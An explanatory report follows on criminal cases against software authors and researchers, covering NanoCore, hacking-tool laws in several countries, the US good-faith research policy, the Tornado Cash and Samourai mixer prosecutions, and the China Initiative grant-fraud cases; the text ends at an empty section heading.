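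A security researcher who examined NanoCore told The Daily Beast that its features were neither malicious nor benign, and that everything depended on intent. James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, said that courts do not usually convict people over tools with lawful uses unless they clearly meant to promote criminal uses. He suspected that the government pursued programmers because it could not find their anonymous customers.

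The indictment was less favorable to Huddleston. It focused mainly on Zachary Shames, a student who had pleaded guilty to selling Limitless, a program that secretly recorded keystrokes. Shames distributed it through Net Seal and made at least a thousand payments to Huddleston. Krebs on Security (2017) quotes prosecutors as saying that the two men supplied Limitless to more than 3,000 people, who used it on over 16,000 computers. Allison Nixon, who researched HackForums for the security company Flashpoint, noted that Net Seal also helped sellers get paid, since PayPal often suspended their accounts. She thought that scolding customers while selling on that site was at best extremely naive.

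Mark Rumold, a lawyer at the EFF, guessed that the government would have to go to trial or offer Huddleston a very favourable plea deal. But prosecutors had Skype logs that the public had not seen, and these showed Huddleston routinely helping buyers use his programs to take over computers secretly, according to Krebs on Security (2018). On 25 July 2017 he pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting and admitted that he had intended his products to be used maliciously (U.S. Department of Justice, *Arkansas Man Pleads Guilty to Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware*, 2017). The maximum sentence was ten years.

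In February 2018 a judge sentenced him to 33 months in prison and two years of supervised release. The U.S. Department of Justice published two accounts of the damage on the same day, with different figures for the number of computers that NanoCore users infected or tried to infect. *Arkansas Man Sentenced to Prison for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2018) gives "tens of thousands", while the local prosecutors' version, *Man Sentenced for Developing and Distributing Prolific Malware* (2018), gives over 100,000.

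Before he pleaded guilty, Huddleston spent a week in jail, and a judge banned him from using the internet. Prosecutors also wanted to take the $60,000 house he had bought with his earnings.

### Why the outcomes differed

| | Sklyarov | Hutchins | Huddleston |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | Supplying a circumvention tool for gain; conspiracy | Ten counts; pleaded guilty to conspiracy and to advertising an interception device | Conspiracy and aiding intrusions; pleaded guilty to aiding |
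| Buyers | The general public | Criminals, through a partner | Members of a hacking forum |
| Evidence of intent | Open sale by his employer | Chats with a buyer he knew was a criminal | Skype logs of help to buyers |
| Outcome | Charges dropped; employer acquitted | Time served, one year's supervised release | 33 months in prison, two years' supervised release |
| Time lost before the outcome | Five months, three weeks of them in jail | Almost two years away from home | Over a year from arrest to sentence, one week of it in jail |

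The private messages mattered more than the code. Kronos was built to steal banking details and NanoCore had plausible lawful uses, yet Huddleston received the heavier sentence. His public warnings and his policy of cutting off hackers would have been a reasonable defence if he had followed that policy in private. Colton Grubbs, who sold a similar program called LuminosityLink, also argued at first that he was not responsible for what his customers did, and he too pleaded guilty.

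Marketing was useful but weaker evidence. The indictment named HackForums eight times. In a court filing quoted in PCrisk's *Creator of Nanocore RAT Sentenced to 33 Months in Prison*, Huddleston accepted that he had broken the law by selling his programs on a site whose users "would likely use the programs for malicious purposes". That admission alone might not have been enough for an American conviction, because *Rosemond* left open whether a seller who knows about a buyer's crime but does not care is an accomplice. Prosecutors did not have to settle that question, because Huddleston also admitted intent.

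Quitting did not protect either man from prosecution. Huddleston had sold the last of his software business two months before the FBI searched his house. Hutchins's move to legitimate research kept him out of prison but did not prevent his conviction. Cooperation may have mattered as well. Michael Hogue, who helped create a much more blatant program called Blackshades, helped the authorities round up about 100 of its users and received probation. When an agent asked Huddleston to cooperate, he asked for a lawyer. This irritated the agent but was probably wise, since Hutchins talked after his arrest and ended up with an extra charge.

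### Laws against hacking tools

The United States has no general ban on hacking tools, so prosecutors had to tie Huddleston to his customers' crimes. Many other countries do have one, largely because of Article 6 of the Budapest Convention, a 2001 treaty on computer crime drafted by the Council of Europe. Under the article, governments agree to punish anyone who makes, sells, obtains or distributes a program "designed or adapted primarily" for illegal access, interception or interference with data or systems, and who intends it to be used for such a crime.

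The treaty's drafters considered covering only programs made exclusively for crime, but thought exclusive criminal purpose would be too hard to prove. They chose "primarily" as a compromise and expected it to exclude most tools with lawful uses. A separate paragraph protects people who make or share a tool for purposes other than crime, such as "the authorised testing or protection of a computer system". The United States joined the treaty in 2006 but reserved the right not to ban tools for damaging data or disrupting systems.

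Britain's section 3A is stricter for people who publish tools. It applies to any program, whatever its design, and requires only that the supplier believe criminals are likely to use it. Huddleston's admission about the users of HackForums would fit that wording closely, and a British prosecutor could have charged him without the Skype logs. The maximum sentence would have been two years, less than he received in the United States.

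Section 3A of the Computer Misuse Act has no exception for testers. Someone who writes an attack program for a client's own network is safe, because a break-in the client has authorised is not a crime. Publishing the program afterwards is riskier, since the author may well believe that some strangers are likely to misuse it, and the Act does not define "likely". The Crown Prosecution Service reduces this risk by asking prosecutors to consider whether the tool is widely available through legitimate channels, whether people commonly use it for lawful purposes, and whether its author developed it solely for crime. But this guidance can change, and it does not bind the courts. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering a legal defence for researchers who find and report flaws.

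Section 202c of Germany's criminal code, in force since 2007, makes it a crime to prepare to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining or distributing a program whose purpose is to commit that offence. The maximum sentence is now two years in prison. The law has no written exception for security testers, and some German researchers took their tools offline when it passed. A security company's director, a lecturer and a Linux user complained to the Federal Constitutional Court that they could no longer work safely.

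The court rejected their complaints in May 2009 because it did not think the law applied to them. Section 202c covers a program only if somebody developed or altered it intending it to be used for crime, and that intention must be objectively visible, for example in the program's form or marketing. Being suitable for crime is not enough. The judges added that people who obtain real malware to test a client's system with permission are not preparing an offence. German testers therefore have firmer protection than British ones, although it comes from a court's interpretation rather than the statute.

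### *Van Buren* and access to computers

A researcher who tests a live system can also be charged for the access itself. The CFAA makes it a crime to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorisation or by exceeding authorised access. For years prosecutors argued that using a permitted computer for a forbidden purpose exceeded authorised access, a reading that could make it a crime to breach a website's terms of service.

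In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court rejected the government's broad reading of "exceeds authorised access" in the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had accepted about $5,000 from a man working with the FBI to look up a licence plate in a police database. He was allowed to use the database, but not for that purpose. The Court held, by six votes to three, that a person exceeds authorised access only by obtaining information from parts of a computer that are off limits to him, such as particular files or folders. Justice Barrett called this a "gates-up-or-down" inquiry and warned that the government's reading would make criminals of millions of ordinary people who break their employers' computer rules.

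The ruling helps researchers who study public websites in ways the owners dislike, but not someone who gets past a login screen, as the Morris worm did by guessing passwords. In a footnote, the Court left open whether a restriction on access has to be a technical barrier or can be a written rule. *Cfaa stories* (Masnick, Cushing and Gellis) reports that in August 2026 the Ninth Circuit held that when an AI agent accesses a computer, a person is doing the accessing.

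### The good-faith research policy

On 19 May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases* defines such research by three conditions:

- The person accesses a computer "solely" for good-faith testing, investigation or correction of a security flaw.
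- They work in a way designed to avoid harm to individuals or the public.
- They use what they learn mainly to make that kind of device or service, or its users, safer.

The word "solely" is the policy's strictest requirement. Crowell & Moring's *DOJ’s Revised Prosecutorial Guidelines* (2022) points out that a researcher's intentions count as well as her methods. A researcher who also hopes to sell what she finds may fall outside the policy, and one who threatens to reveal a flaw unless the owner pays certainly does. The policy also rules out charges based only on trivial breaches, such as lying on a dating profile or checking sports scores at work.

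Prosecutors must consult the Justice Department's computer crime specialists before bringing any CFAA charge. If the specialists advise against it, the prosecutor must inform the Deputy Attorney General and sometimes get her approval. This makes careless prosecution harder, but a defendant cannot enforce the requirement in court. According to Morrison Foerster's *Justice Department Revises Cyber Crime Charging Policy to Shield Good-Faith Security Research*, the revised policy put in writing a position the department had long held informally.

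The policy would not have helped Sklyarov, Hutchins or Huddleston, because it protects people who access computers and all three were charged over software they supplied. It also does not cover charges under other laws, such as the copyright law in Sklyarov's case. Whether it covers tests of AI models is disputed, and HackerOne, which runs programmes that reward people for reporting flaws, published its own voluntary framework for AI research in January 2026 (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

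The department now labels the announcement as archived content that may be outdated. This is weak evidence that the department has dropped the policy, since its 2018 release about Huddleston's sentence has the same label. The page has no notice of withdrawal. The policy is in the Justice Manual, the department's handbook for prosecutors, and a future Attorney General could delete it without asking Congress.

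### Where the policy does not reach

Jenner & Block's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* warns that the policy does not bind state prosecutors or stop companies from suing under the CFAA. An arrest in Iowa shows that federal restraint can matter little when local authorities act. In September 2019 the state's court administration hired the security company Coalfire to test its buildings and networks. Two employees, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, broke into a county courthouse at night, set off the alarm and waited for the police. They showed the deputies a letter authorising the test, and the deputies confirmed it by telephone. The sheriff arrested them anyway, arguing that the state had no right to authorise a break-in at a county building.

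DeMercurio and Wynn spent about 20 hours in jail on burglary charges, even though they had a clearer written contract than most researchers do. Prosecutors reduced the charges to trespass and dropped them in early 2020. The men sued the county, which agreed in January 2026 to pay them $600,000.

The policy also does not protect anyone from foreign prosecutors. In Germany, a programmer investigating a fault for a customer of the software company Modern Solution found a password stored in readable form in the company's program. The password gave access to a database with information about some 700,000 shoppers. He reported the problem, and the police later searched his home and took his equipment. In January 2024 a court in Jülich fined him €3,000 for unauthorised access to data, and a higher court upheld the fine that November. The judges considered the password a protection even though anyone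 who opened the program file could read it. The Constitutional Court's reading of section 202c did not help him, because his offence was using the password, not making a tool.

Researchers also receive threats that never reach a court. Yannick Dixken, an engineer and diving instructor, described one in February 2026. In 2025 he had told a diving insurer that its customer accounts used consecutive numbers as usernames and shared a default password, so a stranger could open them. He had also alerted the authorities in Malta, where the insurer was registered. The insurer's lawyers replied that he might have committed a crime under Maltese law and asked him to sign a promise of confidentiality. He refused. This is his own account, but he did not name the company and had little to gain from inventing the threat.

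## The Tornado Cash developers

Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev wrote Tornado Cash, a program that hides where cryptocurrency came from, and launched it in August 2019. Over the next three years, thieves put more than a billion dollars through it. Unlike Huddleston, who had helped his buyers one by one over Skype, the founders had no need to deal with the thieves, because the central part of the program ran by itself and nobody could switch it off. A Dutch court convicted Pertsev of money laundering in 2024, and a New York jury convicted Storm in 2025 on the least serious of three charges. Both men were still fighting their convictions in the summer of 2026. They say they published code, while prosecutors say they ran a business that they knew served criminals.

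### How the mixer worked

Tornado Cash runs on Ethereum, a network with its own currency, Ether. Ethereum's blockchain is a public record of every payment, which identifies people by addresses, long strings of characters, instead of names. But an employer who pays a salary in Ether knows the employee's address and can watch what he spends from it. Investigators can likewise follow stolen money from address to address until it reaches an exchange that has its customers' identities on record. Mixers such as Tornado Cash break this trail by pooling many people's money and paying it out to new addresses.

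The operators of older mixers held their customers' money, so they could steal it. Tornado Cash instead used smart contracts, which are programs stored on the blockchain that run automatically. The Court of East Brabant (2024), which tried Pertsev, described four Ether pools, which accepted only deposits of 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 Ether respectively. A user who deposited 100 Ether received a secret code called a note. Later he could return from a new address, prove that he had a valid note without revealing which one, and withdraw 100 Ether. Anyone watching could see that one of the depositors had taken money out but not which one, and the more people used a pool, the better it hid each of them.

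The new address also needed some Ether to pay the network's transaction fee, and buying it could reveal who owned the address. Tornado Cash therefore had relayers, independent operators who submitted the withdrawal, paid the fee and deducted their costs from the amount withdrawn.

### What the founders could change

In May 2020 the founders gave up their power to alter the pool contracts. After that, nobody could change them or take them offline, but the founders kept working on the rest of the system.

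| Part | What it did | The founders' control after May 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Pool contracts | Took deposits and paid withdrawals | None |
| Website | Gave ordinary users easy access to the pools | They could release new versions, but others could copy and alter the code |
| Relayer system | Hid who was paying for a withdrawal | They kept developing it, and a new version started in February 2022 |
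| TORN tokens | Gave holders votes on changes to the system | They and a few investors received 30 percent of the tokens |

The TORN tokens appeared in December 2020, when the founders announced that users would govern Tornado Cash by voting. Traders could also buy and sell the tokens, so the founders gained if the service became more popular. They cashed out more than $12 million in profits, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*. Crowell's *Tornado Cash charges set stage for clash over control* explains that American prosecutors alleged some decisions made by vote also brought the founders money.

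The US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash in August 2022. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the Treasury had gone too far, because the law let it block only property, and nobody can own or control the pools' unchangeable contracts. The Treasury lifted the sanctions on 21 March 2025, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). The ruling did not protect the founders from criminal charges, which concerned their own conduct.

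### Pertsev's conviction in the Netherlands

Dutch investigators opened their case on 21 July 2022, after news reports and complaints about stolen money. They identified Pertsev, a Russian living near Amsterdam, from the list of code contributors on the project's public GitHub page, and arrested him on 10 August. Prosecutors charged him with habitually laundering 535,809 Ether, worth about $1.2 billion, from 36 thefts. They counted only publicly known thefts of more than $5 million each. Without those limits, the total was $2.2 billion, almost 30 percent of all the Ether deposited.

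On 14 May 2024 the court convicted Pertsev and sentenced him to 64 months in prison, as the prosecutors had asked. It also confiscated his Porsche and about €1.9 million in cryptocurrency.

The judges treated Pertsev as a perpetrator rather than an accomplice. Dutch law punishes anyone who conceals the origin of criminal money, even without holding the money. The judges held that Tornado Cash itself did the concealing, and that the founders were responsible because it worked as they had designed it. Pertsev said he could not stop the pools, but the judges replied that he had chosen to make them unstoppable and should have built in a way to act against abuse if he had wanted one.

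They did not accept that the users had taken over in December 2020 either. The founders' team held a large share of the tokens and still supplied most of the ideas and code. It kept announcements of some votes off public channels, so few people took part, and it made at least one change without a vote.

The court could convict Pertsev only if it also found intent. Dutch law recognizes a weak form of intent, in which a person knowingly accepts a significant chance that something will happen. This is close to the ordinary Japanese rule on accomplices, which Japan's Supreme Court had found too harsh for software authors when it decided the Winny case. The Dutch judges set no higher threshold for software. They pointed out that financial watchdogs had warned about mixers since 2014, and that Pertsev belonged to chat groups whose members discussed thefts and the arrival of stolen money in Tornado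 Cash.

The best evidence concerned the theft of about $625 million from the network behind *Axie Infinity*, an online game, in March 2022. The FBI attributed the theft to the Lazarus Group, hackers who work for North Korea. A chat between the founders showed that they knew of it before the thieves began moving almost $450 million of the stolen Ether through Tornado Cash on 5 April. The deposits continued for more than six weeks. Police and victims of other thefts also wrote to ask for help, and the founders drafted a standard reply saying they could do nothing.

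Pertsev offered four pieces of evidence that he had not accepted the crimes, and the judges rejected all of them:

- Tornado Cash had a tool with which users could prove where their money came from. Only honest users had any reason to use it.
- From April 2022 the website blocked addresses on a sanctions list. A thief could get round the block by moving the money to another address first, and Pertsev admitted he had known it would not stop hackers.
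- Lawyers had advised the founders that financial regulations did not require them to build in controls. The judges replied that this did not entitle anyone to launder money.
- He had worked openly under his own name. The judges thought he had put an ideology of maximum privacy above the law.

Rechtspraak's *Developer of Tornado Cash gets jail sentence for laundering billions of dollars* (2024), the court's English summary, condenses the reasoning into one sentence: "The user asks, Tornado Cash runs, without asking questions."

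Judith de Boer, a Dutch lawyer who later took on the appeal, criticised the judgment two days after it came out, in Hertoghs Advocaten's *Tornado Cash* (2024). She argued that software cannot commit a crime, any more than a car can cause an accident without a driver. In her view the judges resorted to the idea that it could because Pertsev had never had contact with the thieves, and so could not have been their partner in the ordinary sense. She also objected that knowing in 2022 that thieves used the pools does not prove that he knew it when he built them in 2019, and that by 2022 he could no longer change them.

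Her objection about time is more serious. An appeal court could drop the notion of a guilty program and still convict Pertsev for the website and the relayer system, which he worked on until his arrest. In at least two of the thefts, including the *Axie Infinity* one, the thieves used relayers to withdraw the money. It would be harder to hold him responsible for money that went straight through the pools. The judges suggested that he could have stopped promoting Tornado Cash, warned people about the misuse or reported it to the authorities, but none of these steps would have stopped a deposit.

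The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Alexey Pertsev appeals conviction* (2024) reported that Pertsev appealed within days. He had spent about eight months in custody after his arrest, and he returned to prison on the day of the verdict and stayed there until February 2025. The appeal court had still not set a hearing date when de Boer spoke at a conference in 2026, according to the DeFi Education Fund's *Can Code Commit a Crime?*, and the moderator hoped for a hearing in 2027. She pointed out that people were still using the pools, and asked whether an author should be responsible forever for what others do with code he cannot change.

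### The case against Storm

On 23 August 2023 prosecutors in New York announced charges against Storm and Semenov, according to the IRS's *Tornado Cash founders charged with money laundering and sanctions violations* (2023). Agents arrested Storm, who lived in Washington state. Semenov was out of reach and is still wanted. The indictment had three counts, all of them conspiracies:

- laundering money, with a maximum of 20 years in prison
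- violating the sanctions on North Korea, also with a maximum of 20 years
- operating an unlicensed money transmitting business, with a maximum of five years

A licence would not have protected Storm from the last count, although it sounds like a licensing offence. The statute covers businesses that lack a state licence or have not registered with the Treasury, and any business that moves money the defendant knows to come from crime. Prosecutors at first relied partly on the failure to register. They dropped that allegation in May 2025, after the Justice Department told its prosecutors to stop bringing such charges in cryptocurrency cases, and took the count to trial only on the allegation that Storm knowingly moved criminal money.

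Storm's lawyers moved to dismiss the case, arguing that a program that never holds anyone's money cannot transmit it. Judge Katherine Polk Failla rejected this argument in September 2024. She also rejected a First Amendment defence, reasoning much as the courts did in *Junger* and *Corley* that the government can regulate what code does even if the code is also speech.

According to the law firm Mayer Brown, both sides at Storm's four-week trial in the summer of 2025 accepted that he had not laundered money himself, that he had learned criminals were using Tornado Cash, and that other people used it lawfully. They disagreed about whether he was a willing participant.

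Prosecutors argued that Roman Storm kept running and promoting a service he knew was laundering money because it was making him rich. He continued after the FBI had publicly named the Lazarus Group as the *Axie Infinity* thieves. According to Cryptonewz's (2023) summary of the indictment, employees of exchanges that had lost money asked the founders for help and got none. Storm had told Semenov that they should never "talk as if we own tornado". Jurors also heard about T-shirts with a picture of a washing machine and the slogan "I keep my Ether clean with tornado.cash" (Protos, *Jury finds Roman Storm guilty of 1 of 3 counts*). The shirts prove little, since joking about laundering is not agreeing to launder, but it is easy to see why prosecutors wanted the jury to know about them.

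The defence compared Tornado Cash to encrypted messaging or a hammer, which people can use for good or bad. Storm's lawyers said that most of the money was not linked to crime. They also pointed to his efforts to block some countries and to discussions about blocking particular users.

On 6 August 2025, after nearly a week of deliberation, the jury convicted Storm on the money transmitting count but could not agree on the other two. One plausible explanation is that all the jurors believed he knew where the money came from, but some doubted he had agreed to help the thieves hide it or to break sanctions. Prosecutors asked Failla to jail him at once, citing his Russian connections and his wealth. She refused because she thought he would stay to fight the case. By then, supporters had raised $4.7 million for his defence.

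### The acquittal motion and the retrial

On 30 September 2025 Storm asked Failla to overturn the conviction and acquit him on all counts, in a 103-page filing reported in Blockworks' *Roman Storm seeks acquittal in Tornado Cash trial*. His lawyers argued that prosecutors had not proved criminal intent and were punishing the publication of open-source code. They also said the trial should not have been held in New York, since he lived on the other side of the country.

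DL News' *Roman Storm defends Tornado Cash operation as judge weighs acquittal* describes an April 2026 hearing at which Failla asked the prosecutor Ben Arad whether merely creating Tornado Cash was a crime. He said it was not. When she asked about merely maintaining it, he appeared to say that it was. He reasoned that honest users' deposits make the pools a better hiding place, so any work to attract them could count as helping launderers. "You were doing better before you started talking," Failla told him. She also warned the audience not to read much into her questions.

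Under Arad's argument, anyone who improved a privacy tool while knowing that some of its users were criminals would be at risk, because every privacy tool protects its users better when more people use it. According to Protos' *Judge can't decide if Roman Storm should be acquitted*, a prosecutor even implied that people whose money had mixed with stolen money might be liable too.

Storm's lawyers meanwhile cited a 2026 Supreme Court ruling that Cox, an internet provider, was not responsible for customers who used its service to pirate music. Prosecutors replied in a letter that the decision was "inapposite because the defendant's conduct bears no resemblance" to Cox's (Inner City Press, 2026). Cox was a civil copyright case, and it probably helps Storm more on the two undecided counts than on his money transmitting conviction. Congress made knowledge of the money's origin part of that offence,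 so he cannot simply argue that knowledge is not enough.

Failla had tentatively scheduled a retrial on the two undecided counts for 26 October 2026. On 25 August, with the acquittal motion still pending, she moved it to 26 April 2027, according to The Block's *Tornado Cash developer Roman Storm's retrial pushed back to April 2027* (2026). Storm complained, and court documents confirm, that Chainalysis, which had helped the government trace the money, earned fees as a Tornado Cash relayer in 2022. His objection to the place of trial may have weakened in September, when the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. rejected a similar complaint from the operator of an older mixer, as Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction* reports. That court's decisions do not bind Failla.

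### The Samourai Wallet developers

Keonne Rodriguez and William Lonergan Hill ran Samourai Wallet, a Bitcoin phone app with a built-in mixer. Users kept control of their own money, as they did with Tornado Cash, but each mix went through a company server that the two men could have shut down at any time. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Keonne Rodriguez and William Lonergan Hill*, prosecutors alleged that they had "developed, marketed, and operated" the service and earned millions of dollars in fees.

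Rodriguez and Hill pleaded guilty on 30 July 2025, a week before the Storm verdict, to conspiring to run a business that moved money they knew came from crime. In return, prosecutors dropped a money laundering charge that carried up to 20 years. That November a judge sentenced Rodriguez to five years in prison, the maximum, and Hill to four. They also had to pay fines of $250,000 each and give up about $6 million in fees. President Trump said the next month that he would look at a pardon for Rodriguez.

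Rodriguez and Hill's own statements did a lot to hurt their case, as Huddleston's had hurt his. In a private message, Rodriguez had described mixing as "money laundering for bitcoin", and Hill had recommended Samourai on a dark-web forum to someone who wanted to clean dirty coins.

The Samourai case also showed that a regulator's opinion can give developers little protection. In 2023 staff at FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that oversees money transmitters, told the prosecutors that Samourai probably did not need to register because it never held its customers' money. Defence lawyers learned of this only in 2025. The opinion might have won the developers an acquittal on a pure licensing charge, but it was no defence to a charge of knowingly moving criminal money.

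### Where publishing ended and running a service began

FinCEN's 2019 guidance treats a person who provides an anonymising service as a money transmitter, but not a person who only supplies the software. No court has yet had to decide a case about someone who published a mixer and did nothing more. Storm, Pertsev, Rodriguez and Hill all kept working on their services, and this, more than anything else, made them operators rather than just authors. Arad conceded as much when he said that creating Tornado Cash was no crime. The Dutch judges were harsher because they also held Pertsev responsible for the fixed pools, but they too stressed that he never distanced himself from the project.

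Fees mattered because the American offence requires a business, and charging them made the activity look like one. Dutch law does not require a profit, and the judges in Pertsev's case used his tokens only to show that he had an interest in other people using the service. Someone who runs a similar website without charging fees would be in a better position in New York than in the Netherlands.

These cases differ most clearly from Kaneko's because the founders knew about particular thefts, while Kaneko knew only in general that people misused Winny. Once the founders knew about the *Axie Infinity* theft and could see stolen Ether arriving, they could no longer say that misuse was just a possibility. Although they could still say that they had no way to stop the pools, they had a website, and prosecutors argued that they should have done much more with it.

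Neither country has a general law requiring software to include controls against crime. In both cases prosecutors used the lack of effective controls as evidence of the founders' state of mind. Weak controls were little help as a defence, and the sanctions filter may have hurt Pertsev's case, because he admitted knowing it would fail. The judges did not say how effective a filter would have had to be.

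### The Justice Department's policy and the bills in Congress

On 7 April 2025 Todd Blanche, then the deputy attorney general, sent prosecutors a memo titled "Ending Regulation by Prosecution". He wrote that the Justice Department "is not a digital assets regulator" and would stop pursuing mixers for what their users did. He told prosecutors to stop charging regulatory violations such as unlicensed money transmitting in cryptocurrency cases, unless the defendant knew of the requirement and wilfully broke it. Because of the memo, prosecutors dropped part of the case against Storm, but they kept the part on which the jury convicted him.

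Two weeks after the verdict, Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of the department's criminal division, told a cryptocurrency conference that merely writing code without ill intent is not a crime. He said the department would not approve new charges of knowingly moving criminal money if the software is truly decentralised, only automates payments between users, and gives no third party custody and control of their money. That description might well fit the Tornado Cash pools, but his statement covered only new charges, and the New York prosecutors still asked for a retrial. As with the good-faith research policy, developers cannot enforce this promise in court.

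Some members of Congress want to put the protection into law. The Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act would stop the government from treating a developer as a money transmitter unless he can control users' money. The House passed a version of it in July 2025 as part of a larger cryptocurrency bill, the CLARITY Act, and the Senate was still negotiating its own text in early 2026. A separate House bill, the Promoting Innovation in Blockchain Development Act, would narrow the criminal offence to people who control customers' money. Most developers in Storm's position could then no longer face the charge on which the jury convicted him, but they could still be charged with money laundering, which has never depended on whether the defendant was a money transmitter. The leaders of the Senate Judiciary Committee, Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin, objected in January 2026 that the Senate's version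 of the protection would weaken the law prosecutors use against people who move money for criminals.

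## The China Initiative

Under the Justice Department's China Initiative, American prosecutors charged a number of university scientists between 2018 and 2022, accusing most of them of hiding ties to Chinese institutions on grant applications, visa forms or tax returns. Unlike the prosecution of Roman Storm, who was charged over a program that strangers had misused, these cases involved no misused tool and usually no theft. The government worried that American research would end up serving the Chinese state. Several of the best-known cases failed because prosecutors could not prove that the scientist meant to deceive anyone, or that the missing information mattered.

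### Why the Justice Department began it

Sessions (2018) announced the programme as attorney general in a speech on 1 November 2018, *New Initiative to Combat Chinese Economic Espionage*. He said the Justice Department had charged nobody with spying for China from 2013 to 2016 but had charged three people since the start of 2017, and was also prosecuting five cases of trade secret theft for the Chinese government's benefit. He also said China had broken its 2015 promise not to target American companies for economic gain. The same day, he announced an indictment over the theft of memory-chip designs worth up to $8.75 billion from Micron, an Idaho company. A Taiwanese firm in that case later pleaded guilty and paid a $60 million fine, but in 2024 a judge acquitted its Chinese partner.

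Sessions said that Chinese spies were now targeting research labs and universities as well as defence and intelligence agencies. One of the programme's goals was therefore a strategy for "non-traditional collectors", which *Information About the Department of Justice's China Initiative* (2021) describes as researchers in labs, universities and the defence industry whom China was co-opting to transfer technology. The document also lists goals on foreign investment, supply chains, unregistered foreign agents and Chinese influence on campuses.

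Some of the cases involved real spies. In November 2021 a jury convicted Yanjun Xu, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, of attempting to steal trade secrets. The department's list also included military hackers and a former CIA officer. But when investigators looked for non-traditional collectors among professors, they mostly found incomplete paperwork.

### How a form became a fraud charge

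China runs recruitment schemes, such as the Thousand Talents Plan, that pay scientists abroad to spend part of their time at Chinese institutions. Joining one was not a crime, but American agencies that fund research ask applicants about their other jobs and grants, partly to check that they have enough time for the project and no conflict of interest. Many scientists left out their Chinese positions.

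Prosecutors based two main charges on these omissions. A scientist who submits an incomplete grant application online and receives the money may have committed wire fraud, the crime of obtaining money by deception through electronic communications, which carries up to 20 years in prison. The same omission can also be a false statement to the government, which carries up to five years.

Both charges require the prosecutor to prove that the scientist knew what he was hiding and that the information was material, meaning it could have influenced the agency's decision. Wire fraud also requires intent to cheat the agency out of money or property. The prosecutor does not have to prove that any research went to China, that it was secret, or that the agency received poor work. The charges resembled licensing offences in that the crime lay in the paperwork. According to the physics news service AIP,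 the department argued that concealment, even when no theft took place, was part of a systematic Chinese effort to exploit American research.

Prosecutors brought similar cases over visa forms. They alleged that Juan Tang, a cancer researcher at the University of California, Davis, had lied on her visa application about serving in the Chinese military. They dropped the case on 22 July 2021, days before her trial, and dropped four others against Chinese researchers the next day. The Justice Department's only explanation, according to WilmerHale's *DOJ's "China Initiative" Falters* (2021), was that "recent developments" had led it to reconsider.

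### What the courts found in four cases

Anming Hu, a nanotechnology researcher at the University of Tennessee and a Canadian citizen, was the first academic to face trial under the programme. Agents arrested him in February 2020, and prosecutors charged him with wire fraud and false statements. Hu had worked on NASA grants without telling the agency about his post at Beijing University of Technology. Congress had barred NASA from spending money on joint projects with China or Chinese-owned companies, and the government interpreted this rule to cover Chinese universities.

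Hu's jury could not agree on a verdict in June 2021, and the judge, Thomas Varlan, declared a mistrial. Hu then asked Varlan for an acquittal, which a judge can grant if no reasonable jury could convict on the evidence. Varlan granted it in September. Times Higher Education's *China spying case ends as US judge acquits Anming Hu* quotes his finding that there was "no evidence that the defendant intended to deceive Nasa". Hu might have broken NASA's rule, but the government had not shown that he knew the rule covered his conduct.

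At trial, the lead FBI agent admitted that he had used false information to put Hu on the no-fly list. Hu spent more than a year under house arrest and lost his job, although the university later rehired him. His lawyer, Phil Lomonaco, said that agents under orders to find Chinese economic espionage had "concocted a crime where one did not exist".

In January 2021, agents arrested Gang Chen, a mechanical engineer at MIT and an American citizen. Prosecutors said that he had hidden from the Department of Energy his contracts, appointments and awards in China, and added charges over a tax return and an unreported foreign bank account. They dropped all the charges a year later, after Energy Department officials told them that his grant application had not required him to disclose the ties in question, so the omission could hardly have been a deception. Rachael Rollins, the local US attorney,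 said that her office could no longer meet its burden of proof. MIT supported Chen and paid for his defence, which very few suspects can count on.

Franklin Tao, a chemical engineer at the University of Kansas, won his case only after almost five years. Agents arrested him in August 2019 for concealing a position at Fuzhou University, and in April 2022 a jury convicted him on three counts of wire fraud and one of making a false statement. The trial judge, Julie Robinson, threw out the wire fraud convictions that September. She accepted that Tao had been deceptive, but saw no evidence that he had defrauded the funding agencies of money or property, since he had done the research they paid for. She sentenced him to time served on the remaining count.

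That count concerned a conflict-of-interest form Tao had submitted to his own university. In July 2024 a federal appeals court reversed the conviction, two to one, because prosecutors had not identified any funding agency decision that the form could have influenced. Unlike Hu, Tao had lost on intent but won on materiality. The university had already dismissed him.

Charles Lieber, the chair of Harvard's chemistry department, was the best-known defendant and one of the few who were not of Chinese descent. Wuhan University of Technology had agreed to pay him up to $50,000 a month plus living expenses, and more than $1.5 million for a laboratory. Prosecutors had evidence that he lied to Defense Department investigators who asked about the Thousand Talents Plan, and that he caused Harvard to give a false answer to the National Institutes of Health, so their case did not rely on an omission from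 an application. He had also left income off his tax returns and failed to report a Chinese bank account. After his arrest in January 2020 he talked to the FBI, as Hutchins had, and the jury saw a recording of the interview.

The jury convicted Lieber on all six counts in December 2021. Prosecutors asked for 90 days in prison, but in April 2023 the judge sentenced him to the two days he had already spent in custody, followed by two years of supervised release, including six months of home confinement. He also had to pay a $50,000 fine and restitution to the IRS. In 2025 he took a post at a Tsinghua University graduate school in Shenzhen.

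Other researchers pleaded guilty, so no jury weighed the evidence of their intent. Song Guo Zheng, a rheumatology professor in Ohio, admitted making false statements in a scheme involving immunology grants and was sentenced to 37 months in prison in May 2021. He also had to repay more than $3.4 million to the National Institutes of Health and about $413,000 to his university. Turab Lookman, a scientist in New Mexico, got five years of probation and a $75,000 fine for one false statement to the Department of Energy.

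### Counting the cases

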